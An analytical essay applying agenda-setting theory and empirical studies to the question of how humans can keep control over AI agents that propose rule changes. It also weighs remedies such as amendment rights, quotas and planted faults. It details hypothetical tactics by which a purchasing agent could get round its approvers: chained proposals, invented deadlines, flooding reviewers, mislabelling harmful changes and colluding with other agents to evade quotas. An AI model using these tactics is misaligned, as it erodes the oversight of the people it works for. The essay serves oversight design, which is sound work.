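The voters also seem to have misjudged the fallback. They behaved as though state aid, which averaged $229 per pupil, did not exist. Since the aid would have continued after a no vote, rejection was less drastic than they thought. Ladha and colleagues estimate that nearly every district would have been above the closure threshold if voters had counted the aid correctly. A proposer therefore benefits when approvers believe the fallback is bad, whether or not it is. The purchasing agent gains if the approvers think a no vote will stop all purchases, when it would only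 leave the limit at $2,000.

Romer and Rosenthal had a stake in their own theory, but other researchers reached a similar conclusion. In *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (1996), Stevens and Mason studied Oregon referendums between 1981 and 1986. They found that large districts used low fallback budgets, and the implied threat of closing schools, to obtain more than the median voter wanted. In *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992), Romer, Rosenthal and Vincent Munley examined 544 New York State districts in 1975–76. Large districts there also behaved more like budget maximisers, while small ones made proposals closer to the median voter's wishes, perhaps because their superintendents had more personal contact with voters.

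All these studies compare one district with another. Places that spent little on schools in 1916 may have differed in other lasting ways, which control variables cannot fully rule out. A change in Oregon law provided a different kind of evidence. In May 1987 the state's voters passed a measure, known as the "safety net", that allowed districts to levy property taxes up to the last amount voters had approved, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987) reported that 19 districts used it after losing votes in August, and 18 more did so after the September 15 elections.

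From 1987, if Oregon voters rejected a school budget, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending in dollars instead of closed schools. *The twilight of the setter* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) compared the period before 1987 with the years from 1987 to 1990. It found that this safety net "sharply limited" the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. Other things may have changed in Oregon in those years, which weakens a comparison over time. The earlier comparisons between districts have different weaknesses, so the agreement between the two kinds of study makes the finding more persuasive. The period available for comparison was short because voters also capped local property taxes in 1990 (Education Week, 2003).

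A fallback of this kind protects voters from the next excessive request, but it also preserves any gain from the last one. If the purchasing agent has already obtained a limit of 8, making 8 the fallback prevents a further rise but also keeps the earlier one. In Oregon, only inflation eroded such gains, because the law fixed the fallback in dollars.

### When the proposer can keep proposing

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the setter puts one proposal to a vote. An AI agent can draft another in seconds, and each proposal that passes becomes the rule that stays in place if the next one fails. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) analysed a single setter who makes a series of proposals before a deadline. In each round the setter proposes an alternative to the current rule, and the majority's choice becomes the current rule for the next round.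 The rule in place after the last round takes effect. The voters know everyone's preferences, look ahead to the final result and vote accordingly.

One of their examples has three voters and four policies. In the company's terms, W, X, Y and Z are complete purchasing policies, and Z is in force now.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent (no vote) | W | X | Y | Z |
| Approver A | Z | W | X | Y |
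| Approver B | X | Y | Z | W |
| Approver C | Y | Z | W | X |

All three approvers prefer Z to W. With three rounds of proposals, the agent nevertheless gets W.

In the last round, the agent will propose the policy it likes best among those that a majority prefers to the current rule. φ(*p*) denotes this policy when the current rule is *p*. If the rule is Z, approvers B and C would accept Y, and no policy the agent likes better would win a majority against Z, so φ(Z) = Y. If the rule is Y, approvers A and B would accept X, so φ(Y) = X. If the rule is X, approvers A and C would accept W, so φ(X) = W.

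Now suppose two rounds remain, Z is in force and the agent proposes Y. If the approvers refuse, they will get φ(Z), which is Y. If they accept, they will get φ(Y), which is X. A and B prefer X to Y, so the proposal passes and the final result is X. By the same reasoning, if Y is in force with two rounds left, the final result is W.

So the agent proposes Y in the first of three rounds. The approvers know that accepting leads to W and refusing leads to X. A and C prefer W to X, so they vote yes. All three approvers prefer Z to W, but nobody has made a mistake, because each knows that a majority will abandon Z before the deadline and votes accordingly.

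Ali and colleagues prove that this holds generally. They call a decision *manipulable* if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. Suppose the set of policies is finite, nobody's preferences contain ties, and there are enough rounds. Then the setter always gets its favourite, whatever the starting rule, if and only if the decision is manipulable. For a set of *k* policies, *k* − 1 rounds are enough. The setter only needs to make the best available proposal each time, without announcing a plan or promising anything.

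The result depends heavily on how many issues are at stake. A decision about a single number is not manipulable when the setter wants more than the median voter does. Once the purchase limit reaches 8, the agent wants to raise it and a majority wants to lower it, so repeated proposals leave it at 8. With three or more separate numerical issues, almost every pattern of preferences is manipulable in the standard model, in which people prefer policies closer to their ideal. This holds even if the approvers nearly agree with one another and the agent wants something very different.

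So an agent that is stuck at 8 has a reason to combine the limit with other questions, such as which suppliers need no vetting and how often auditors check the orders. Ali and colleagues show that adding an issue can help the setter even if it already has the rule it wants on that issue. The extra issue gives it more ways to assemble a different majority for each step.

A proposer can also manipulate decisions about how to share benefits. Suppose each approver runs a department, and the policy also determines whose orders the agent handles first. If an approver has a good place in the queue, the agent can take it away and share the benefit among the others. Ali and colleagues show that with *n* voters, of whom *q* must agree, the proposer needs at most *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. For five approvers and a simple majority, this is 5/2, or three rounds.

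Requiring small steps helps the approvers in the single-number example, but it can hurt them when there are several issues. Suppose the company adopted something like Artikis's cap on how far a proposal may move the rules, and let the agent raise the limit by at most 1 at a time. If the approvers judged each step on its merits, the limit would go to 3, 4 and 5 and then stop, because only two approvers want more than 5. The agent does much better with one large jump from a bad fallback. When there are several issues, the agent can use a series of small steps, each popular on its own, to reach a policy that everyone dislikes.

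A deadline can also help the proposer. Ali and colleagues compare their result with earlier models in which the setter can go on proposing for as long as its proposals keep passing. Under those rules, the agent in the four-policy example gets only Y. Once Y is in force, the approvers refuse X because they can see that X would lead to W, and B and C prefer Y to W. With a deadline, the agent can propose X in the last round, and the approvers can accept it because everyone knows the agent will have no chance to go on to W.

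So an agenda setter does best with several rounds and a fixed deadline, and Ali and colleagues suggest that it may invent a crisis to create that deadline. A purchasing agent has nearly ideal conditions if it announces that the supplier's offer closes on Friday and then submits three proposals by Thursday night. Limiting it to one proposal before any deadline would remove most of the advantage; in the example, an agenda setter with one round gets Y.

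The theorem applies to people with perfect foresight, but real approvers and agents know far less about each other. Ali and colleagues mention evidence that committee chairs in the US Congress have more influence over policy than other members, and that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural powers. This suggests that agenda control is valuable in practice, but not that anyone has used it to become a dictator. Approvers might protect themselves by voting as a bloc, which Ali and colleagues leave for later work. In the example, all three would be better off with a pact to keep Z than with W, but B and C would be tempted to break the pact as soon as the agent offered them Y.

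### A panel or a single ratifier

Different steps in the chain from Z to W need different majorities. A and B prefer X to Y, but A and C prefer W to X. A single ratifier has no shifting majorities, so the rule would not end up at W. If A alone had to approve changes, the rule would stay at Z. With B alone it would become X, and with C alone it would become Y.

A person with consistent preferences doesn't prefer rule A to B, B to C and C to A. A ratifier who looks ahead can keep the present rule by refusing every proposal, and so never has to accept a final result that is worse than that rule. Ali and colleagues' result on shared benefits likewise covers only voting rules under which no single voter has a veto. The veto is an argument for human ratification even if humans are no wiser than agents, because any single veto holder would break the chain of proposals.

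The power to refuse protects a ratifier only from outcomes worse than the present rule. The ratifier with an ideal of 5 still ends up with a limit of 8, which that person likes no better than the present limit of 2, so the agent takes all the benefit of the change. The power to refuse is worth little if the present rule is terrible. A single ratifier can also have unusual views. One with an ideal of 7 would accept a limit as high as 12, while the panel would accept no more than 8.

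If a company requires both approvals, the agent's proposal can't exceed either the panel's ceiling of 8 or the ratifier's own ceiling. With a ratifier at 4 the result is 6, and with one at 7 it is 8. When the agent proposes raising the limit, adding a ratifier can only lower the outcome or leave it unchanged. But the ratifier's veto makes it harder to remove a bad rule, including one that an earlier ratifier approved by mistake.

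### Letting approvers amend, propose and reopen

Every result so far assumes that only the agent can put options to a vote. The most direct remedy is to let the approvers amend its proposals. Suppose the agent asks for 8 and an approver proposes 5 instead. The approvers at 3, 4, 5 and 6 are all closer to 5 than to 8, so the amendment passes by four votes to one. The amended proposal then beats the fallback of 2 by the same margin. On a single-number issue like this one, no other limit can beat the median approver's ideal in a majority vote, so the agent's opening request no longer affects the outcome.

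The details of the procedure can undo this benefit. If the agent can withdraw an amended proposal, the approvers are back to choosing between 8 and 2. The approvers also need the right to write amendments themselves, which a procedure described as open to amendment may not give them. Ali and colleagues compare several legislative procedures, including one known as the open rule, and find that they all lead to the same outcome as long as the setter writes every proposal.

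Approvers also need the right to propose changes themselves. An agent that benefits from the current rule can propose nothing, which leaves them nothing to amend. If most approvers think the limit has become too high, one of them must be able to put a lower figure to a vote. Drafting such a proposal takes work and some knowledge of purchasing, so approvers who depend on the agent to draft every rule may be unable to use this right.

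Free amendment can make it harder to reach a decision. Romer and Rosenthal's bridge example shows that when voters compare new designs with an old bridge that lies outside the range of alternatives, every option can lose to some other option. Debate could then go on forever, whereas an agenda setter always produces a decision. For a routine purchasing policy, the company might reasonably accept some loss of control to settle the matter.

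A competing proposer can help approvers who lack time to draft alternatives. Suppose the company also has an audit agent that wants the limit as low as possible. The approvers first choose between the two agents' proposals, then compare the winner with the fallback. If the purchasing agent asks for 8 and the audit agent for 3, the approvers at 3, 4 and 5 choose 3. The purchasing agent would have done better to ask for 6, which beats 3, but the audit agent could then have won with 5. Each has to move towards the median approver to win. A second purchasing agent with the same aims would have no reason to propose a lower limit, so the number of proposers matters less than whether their aims differ.

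Even with rival proposers, the order of proposals can give one of them control over the outcome. *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting*, by Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, studies a process in which several people propose in turn and each successful proposal replaces the previous one. When policies distribute benefits among the participants and enough people have a turn, the last proposer is effectively a dictator. Rival agents would then compete to propose last. A company that uses rival proposers should therefore reserve the last amendment for the approvers.

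Requiring the agent to offer more than one option may be a less burdensome safeguard, but someone else has to choose the extra option. In the early 1980s Oregon let school districts put either one budget or two to the voters at the same time. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2014), in *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, derive the prediction that a setter with this choice should make only one proposal, which suggests that extra options tend to weaken its position. But a strategic agent that picks the extra option itself can avoid this. If the approvers vote on each option separately against the fallback, the agent can offer 8 and 13. The approvers will reject 13 and pass 8 as before, and 8 may even look moderate by comparison.

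US states that let citizens put their own proposals on the ballot offer some practical evidence on rival proposers. Berry (2014), in *Direct versus Representative Democracy*, reports that these states have taxed and spent significantly less than others since at least the mid-1970s, as one would expect if legislators act as high-spending agenda setters and citizens' initiatives restrain them. Berry also points out that this research compares states decades after they adopted the initiative, so the states may have differed all along. *Political resource allocation*, an article on the benefits and costs of voter initiatives, complicates the theory by arguing that the effect depends on how far representatives' aims differ from voters' and on how uncertain voters' preferences are.

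Approvers can also keep the power to reopen a rule after adopting it, but they gain little if they can only repeal the new limit and return to the old one. With the limit at 8, the approvers at 3 and 4 would favor a return to 2, the approver at 5 would be indifferent, and the other two would oppose it. The agent chose 8 so that this vote would fail. If the approvers can also propose a new figure, they can replace 8 with 5 by four votes to one, and no higher proposal from the agent would then pass.

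Frequent reopening makes planning difficult, because people and agents cannot rely on a rule that may change at any moment. A company could reduce this problem by giving the approvers a fixed window, such as the first six months after a limit takes effect, in which any two of them can force a vote on a different figure. The agent would not be allowed to make proposals during that window, so it could not use the reopened question to ask for more.

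## Do people who must ratify a change examine it?

The approvers in the purchasing example lost some control to the agent even though they understood every proposal. Real approvers have other work to do and may sign a rule they have only skimmed. When that happens, the agent is choosing the rule, although the approvers formally make the final decision.

### The right to decide and control of the decision

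Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions suggest. Real authority then moves to the people who know most, without any change in who has the right to decide.

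In their model, a principal and an agent choose among several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. Some would be disastrous, so neither will pick one blindly. The agent learns what the projects are worth with probability *e*, and the principal does so with probability *E*. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, at increasing cost. A principal who learns the facts picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. If only the agent learns them, he recommends his own favourite, worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

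*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of investigating.

A principal who has learned nothing does best to accept the recommendation, because she expects *αB* from accepting and zero from refusing. Learning the facts herself is worth (1 − *αe*)*B*. Suppose *B* is 100 and *α* is 0.8. Being informed is worth 60 to her if the agent finds an answer half the time (*e* = 0.5), but only 20 if it always finds one (*e* = 1). As agents become more capable, a ratifier has less reason to check them, even if their aims differ from hers as much as ever.

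The same logic applies to a stream of small rule changes. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes, of which 95 earn the company $1,000 each and five lose it $5,000 each. Approving them all unread brings in $70,000. Careful review would catch the five bad ones and save $25,000, but at $300 a proposal it would cost $30,000, so the company is better off not reading them. If each bad change lost $50,000, approving everything would lose $155,000, and careful review would save $250,000 for the same $30,000.

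This calculation treats bad proposals as accidents that arrive at a steady rate. A strategic agent that knows its proposals are approved unread can send more bad ones or make them worse, and a long record of harmless changes makes people less likely to read the next proposal.

Aghion and Tirole also ask when a subordinate will volunteer information that makes the principal's investigation easier. The subordinate gains from the principal being informed only if her favourite project gives him a share of his best possible benefit greater than *e*, the probability that he finds his own favourite. An agent that nearly always finds what it wants therefore does better if the ratifier stays uninformed, which gives it a reason to write proposals that are hard to check, even if they contain no lies.

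In the model, closer checking reduces effort, because a subordinate who expects the principal to overrule him works less hard. This is a real concern with human staff but probably a smaller one with software. However, an agent whose developers reward it for approved proposals might learn to stop suggesting anything controversial.

Aghion and Tirole note an exception. If one of the plausible projects would hurt the principal, and she can verify what the agent shows her, she can refuse to approve any project until he proves that his recommendation is not the harmful one. A ratifier who cannot judge whether $6,000 is a sensible limit can still refuse it until someone shows her, from the payment records, how many frauds the $2,000 limit stopped.

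### Voters who don't know what is in the proposal

*Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information* (Lupia, 1992) changes what voters know in Romer and Rosenthal's take-it-or-leave-it vote. They know the current policy and their own wishes, but they don't know what the proposal contains or what its author wants, while the author knows all of this.

Voters can't tell a moderate proposal from an extreme one, so moderating it would win no votes, and the author proposes exactly what it wants. Whether the proposal passes depends on what voters guess about it and how much they dislike the current policy. If the five purchasing approvers read nothing, the agent could ask for a limit of 50 instead of 8 with the same chance of success.

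Voters can do better if making a proposal is costly and they know roughly what it costs. The cost deters authors from proposing tiny changes, so any proposal must lie at least some distance *ε* from the current policy. A voter whose ideal is within *ε*/2 of the current policy can safely vote no without reading the proposal. In the purchasing case, suppose submitting a proposal costs the agent as much as it would gain from a $3,000 rise. Any increase it proposes must then raise the limit from $2,000 to at least $5,000. The approver whose ideal limit is $3,000 prefers the current limit to any such increase and can reject it unread, while the other four still have to guess.

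Voters can also rely on an endorsement from someone they trust who knows the proposal. In Lupia's model, the endorser reveals only whether the proposal lies above or below the current policy, and everyone who wants to move the policy the other way votes no. This would protect the company from an agent trying to cut the limit, but not from an excessive increase, because all five approvers want some increase. They would need an endorser who tells them how large the increase is.

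Lupia tested the effect of cost in laboratory elections:

| What voters knew | Votes matching those of a fully informed voter | Elections with the outcome an informed majority preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the proposal | 164 of 246 (67%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| That the proposal was costly to make | 212 of 289 (73%) | 69 of 80 (86%) |
| Everything | 233 of 246 (95%) | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |

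Outcomes improved much more than individual votes did. Forty elections with free proposals produced 246 votes, but eighty with costly ones produced only 289, so the proposer probably made no proposal in roughly two fifths of the costly elections. Lupia counts an uncontested election as a correct outcome, so the cost seems to have helped at least as much by keeping proposals off the ballot as by informing the voters.

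Some evidence on endorsements comes from outside the laboratory. In November 1988 Californians voted on five rival plans to reform insurance, and Lupia surveyed voters as they left the polls. Voters who could not answer questions about the plans, but knew where prominent groups stood, voted much like similar voters who could answer those questions.

### What cheap drafting takes away

In 1988, successful sponsors spent an average of $755,000 to get a measure onto the California ballot. A language-model agent can draft another rule for a few cents. As the cost of a proposal falls towards zero, so does *ε*, and approvers can no longer infer anything from a proposal's existence. The cost also stops filtering out proposals that are unlikely to pass, because an agent has no reason to hold them back.

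The economist Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, describes the same loss in US federal rulemaking, where agencies must invite public comments on proposed regulations. Writing a detailed comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer's time, so a good one was a sign that its author had something at stake and something to say. AI can now write an expert-sounding comment for anyone. Broughel expects agencies to respond by discounting all comments, which would give people with real knowledge less reason to send them. He doesn't measure these effects, but fake comments were being submitted in large numbers before language models were widely available. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet regulation were fabricated.

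Endorsements can still help approvers judge proposals that took little effort to draft, but only if approvers know who made the endorsements. An agent can write a glowing assessment of its own proposal as easily as it can write the proposal.

### How often people say yes

The best data on how people respond to an AI agent's requests come from programming. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before running commands or changing files. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention.

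Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of the commands were harmless. How often people avoid the requests is more telling. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, and many of these permissions were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had at some point switched the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests off. A standing permission changes the approval rule itself, so an agent that sends enough requests may no longer need approval for each one.

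Anthropic then ran a controlled test with 1,053 hired professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study and were not told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request on screen with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

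Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default, so it had a product decision to defend. The testers also had little to lose because they were working in a test environment, and people guarding their own files might do better. But the command was meant to be obviously dangerous, and a bad rule change is usually much harder to recognise. The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

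Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode let through. Requiring the testers' approval as well as auto mode's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Human ratification may therefore add very little when a person reviews every item after a good automated check.

Expertise helps people catch wrong AI suggestions, but these suggestions can still mislead specialists judging one case at a time in their own field. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% and about 46% correctly.

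Claude Code users are much less likely to approve a plan for a whole task than a single command, and they reject 39% of plans. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, because a user may reject a plan only to get something different. Plans are less frequent than commands, cover more, and bear directly on what the user wants. A single proposal to raise the purchase limit from $2,000 to $8,000 resembles a plan, while forty one-line amendments to the purchasing policy resemble a stream of commands. An agent that controls the size and number of its proposals can therefore influence how closely people read them.

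### When the proposer argues its case

A ratifier who does think about a change may ask the agent to explain it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive such an explanation could be. They ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

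The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and doing about eight hours of paid research. Professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 points and members of the public by 4.7. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

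The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the debaters, who by then had received extra coaching, fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

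These findings may apply only partly to someone ratifying a rule. The participants were paid volunteers with no responsibility for the policies they discussed. A manager who will have to answer for a bad purchasing rule has more reason to be careful and may have colleagues to consult. Knowledge also helps a little, since the AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among the less informed. Finally, the experiments measured shifts on a scale, and a 13-point shift changes a yes-or-no decision only for people who were already fairly close to switching between yes and no.

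Other differences favour the agent. Participants did not know their persuader, whereas a ratifier may have worked with the purchasing agent for months and found it reliable. The agent also knows the subject better than the ratifier and can argue for every proposal it makes. A capable agent could probably talk some ratifiers into changes they would otherwise refuse, though the 13-point figure does not apply directly to an approval panel.

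When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to protect a ratifier who signs on the day of the conversation, but it is a reason to wait between hearing the agent's case and deciding. A delay of months would be impractical for most rules, and the follow-up doesn't show how much of the effect wears off in a week.

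A limit on length has more direct support. A company could require the agent to make its case once, in writing, in a few hundred words, with no conversation afterwards. The experiment restricted speed and length together, so its results don't show which mattered more, but a short written case would restrict both.

### AI-drafted rules at the US Department of Transportation

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini model draft federal regulations. The report drew on department records and interviews with six employees. At a demonstration in December, attended by more than 100 staff, a presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, later told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule could go from an idea to a complete draft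 ready for White House review in 30 days. According to notes of the meeting, he said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone."

Under this plan, officials would keep all their formal authority, but it is doubtful how much real authority they would have. One employee understood the presenter to mean that staff would proofread what the AI produced. The presenter seemed unconcerned about errors because staff would catch them, but the sample document he generated appeared to lack the text of the regulation. At 20 minutes a draft, one person could produce 24 drafts in an eight-hour day, and the department would have fewer experts to read them. It had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers.

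A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time. The department did not respond to ProPublica's questions. Two technology officials in the administration doubted its claim to be leading the way, and one called it "very much a marketing thing". In April, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) still described the plan as something the department was reportedly considering. There is good evidence of a plan and a demonstration, but only one person's account of one draft, and no good evidence yet that officials approved an AI-drafted safety rule without examining it.

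AI has spread further in reading public comments than in drafting rules. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* describes several agencies that use or are testing AI to manage public comments, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If AI drafts a rule and also summarises the objections to it, the official who signs the rule could end up examining neither directly.

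Unlike a company's purchasing panel, US agencies face courts that can strike down a regulation if the agency ignored a significant comment or failed to reason properly. Former officials have warned that careless use of AI makes such rulings more likely. This risk gives officials a reason to read a rule before they sign it, at least when somebody is willing to challenge it.

### The arithmetic of volume

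If each of the five purchasing approvers can spend four hours a week on rule changes, and a careful reading takes 40 minutes, each can carefully read six proposals a week.

| Proposals per week | Minutes available for each | Share one approver can read carefully |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 100% |
| 12 | 20 | 50% |
| 40 | 6 | 15% |
| 200 | 1.2 | 3% |

Suppose the agent sends 40 proposals and one of them is harmful. If each of the five approvers independently picks six at random to read, there is a 56% chance that at least one of them reads the harmful one. The chance that at least three read it, the number needed to vote it down, is only about 3%. The panel's protection therefore depends on whether an approver who spots the problem can alert the rest. With 200 proposals, the chance that anyone reads the harmful one falls to 14%.

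The five approvers could divide the proposals so that one of them reads each proposal carefully. Together they could then cover 30 proposals a week, but the other four would vote on each one by trusting the colleague who read it, so one person would in effect ratify each proposal.

Adding reviewers will not keep up with an agent's proposals for long. The agent can go from 40 proposals to 200 with almost no extra effort, but giving each one the same attention would take five times as many reviewers.

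### Does rationing work?

A limit on how many proposals each agent may send would stop a single agent from overwhelming the panel by itself, and ordinary software could enforce it.

But limiting how many changes each agent can propose does not limit the total. An agent that has used up its quota can ask another to submit a change for it, and agents that want the same thing can take turns proposing it.

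The number of proposers can also grow quickly, because a company or another agent can start new copies of an agent. A quota of two proposals a month for each purchasing agent would achieve little if the company runs 50 of them. The limit should apply to the total number of proposals the panel receives, and should be based on the hours its members have. In the example, that means six proposals a week if every member is to read every proposal.

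A fixed total also restores some of the information that approvers lost when drafting became easy. An agent with one slot has to choose one idea over its others, so the approvers can infer that it thinks this change matters more than the ones it left out, although its reasons may not be ones the company would share.

If several agents share a quota, one could use it up to keep out a rival's proposal, such as a request to lower the limit. Part of the quota should therefore go to proposers with different aims, and part to the approvers. A quota also encourages agents to pack more into each proposal, so the length and scope of proposals need limits too.

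### Analysts, written reasons and planted faults

An independent analyst can act as Lupia's endorser by reading each proposal and telling the approvers what it would change. This works only if the approvers have good reason to trust the analyst and the analyst reports what the approvers care about. For example, it is much more useful to tell them that an amendment would let an agent spend $8,000 without asking anyone than to tell them that it is consistent with current policy.

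The analyst could be another AI system. The 89% that auto mode caught is encouraging, but blocking a dangerous command is easier than judging whether a rule will turn out badly. Deliberate attacks are also more likely to get through than random faults. When the safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past auto mode, the check at first missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Somebody would still have to check the analyst now and then, and Schneider warns in *Constitutional agents for online governance* that AI in governance may simply replace the work of managing people's activities with the work of managing bots.

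Whether requiring written reasons helps depends on who writes them. Reasons from the proposer are easy to produce, since a language model will supply as many as anyone asks for. It is more useful to have the approver write two or three sentences on what the change does, who could lose by it and what evidence decided the matter. An approver who has not read the proposal will find that difficult, unless they ask an AI system to write the answer. Broughel adds that the reasons an agency publishes may not be the real reasons for its decision. Aghion and Tirole's exception suggests a stricter requirement, that the approver name the worst plausible effect of the change and cite evidence from a record the agent did not produce that this effect is unlikely.

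A company can plant faulty proposals to measure approvers' attention as well as their independence. Anthropic's experiment is a model of how to do this safely, since approving the dangerous command never caused anything dangerous to run. A company would need someone outside the panel to keep a list of the planted proposals and stop any that pass. If the approvers catch only three out of 20, ratification is mostly a formality, while catching 15 gives the company some grounds for confidence, though only about the kinds of fault it planted. The tests also use up reading time. Two planted proposals among 40 in a week are a modest burden, but two among six make up a third of the week's reading.

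Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*. Some systems require the user to watch while the agent works on something sensitive, but they warn against relying on this because a person can sit in front of a screen without paying attention. Similarly, a rule that a proposal must stay open for ten minutes before anyone can approve it doesn't ensure that anyone examines it.

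### Is it a mistake not to read everything?

One could object that all these remedies address the wrong problem, because attention is scarce and a ratifier who reads every proposal with equal care wastes most of it on changes that don't matter. Aghion and Tirole argue that even the best-designed organisations are, in a sense, always overloaded, because a superior with time to check everything has too few people working for her. On this view, users who approve routine commands with little scrutiny and reject 39% of plans are doing roughly what they should. Even the testers who missed the dangerous command may have been sensible, since it could not hurt them.

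Selective reading is a good reason not to treat a high approval rate as a scandal, but the argument is weaker when the proposer is strategic. Selective reading works only if approvers can tell which proposals deserve attention before reading them, and the agent writes the title, chooses the size of the change and decides what to send with it. If approvers read everything labelled "spending limit" and skip everything labelled "supplier records", a strategic agent will tend to present a harmful change to the spending limit as a change to supplier records.

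Approvers should choose which proposals to read by a method that the agent can't influence. They could read every proposal that changes certain protected parts of the rules, which ordinary software can identify by comparing the old and new text, plus a random sample of the rest. Random reading can deter bad proposals as well as catch them. If approvers read a share *p* of proposals, a bad proposal that would gain the agent *G* is not worth sending when the agent would lose more than *G*(1 − *p*)/*p* if caught. If they read 15%, the loss has to be about 5.7 times the gain. Barring the agent from making proposals for several months might be enough, provided that its choices respond to such a loss, which the company would have to test.

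Treating unread proposals as approved would reward the agent for sending more. The company can let them lapse, or let them take effect only where any loss would be small and easy to reverse, as with a change to the wording of an order form. A higher spending limit would never qualify, so it would have to wait until enough approvers had read it.

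## Does the way a proposal is presented decide whether it passes?

Approvers who make time for a rule change still depend on what the ballot shows them, which may be a title, a summary, a forecast of the effects or the full text. The most direct test of how these materials affect a vote is GovSim-SelfGovern, the simulation that Gregory Rehm of Meta describes in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*

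### A fishery with five voters

Five agents, all running on the same language model, share a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 fish a round. An agent that catches fewer draws on its savings and starves if they run out. The fish left in the lake double before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. At a capacity of 100, the agents can take 50 fish a round indefinitely but need only 35. In a harder version, capacity falls to 65, and all five survive only if they save enough early. In a fatal version, it falls to 56, which yields 28 fish a round, enough for only four agents.

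Each round, the agents fish, discuss the rules and may propose laws. Software tests each proposed law on a copy of the current state (a dry run) and sends faulty ones back for repair. The agents then vote, and any law that wins a majority runs automatically from then on. Laws can cap catches, redistribute savings or remove a member from the fishery. Rehm counted a run as a success if it reached round 12 without anyone starving. Deliberate removals did not count as starvation.

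| Lake capacity | Success without law-making | Success with majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 0% | 2.5% |

Each figure covers 40 runs, five with each of eight models. The evidence for the gain under abundance is weak, although the gain looks large. If law-making had no effect, a difference like this would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the probability to 21%, well above the usual 5% threshold.

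The agents often thought of reducing the number of members, the obvious remedy on the fatal lake, but they seldom voted for it. Of their 2,171 valid proposals across the three lakes, 464 could remove someone. Voters passed only 13 of these (2.8%), compared with 35.4% of the catch caps. They passed 1.6% of the removal laws when the dry run named a member who would be removed, and 7.1% when the removal depended on a condition that the lake had not yet met.

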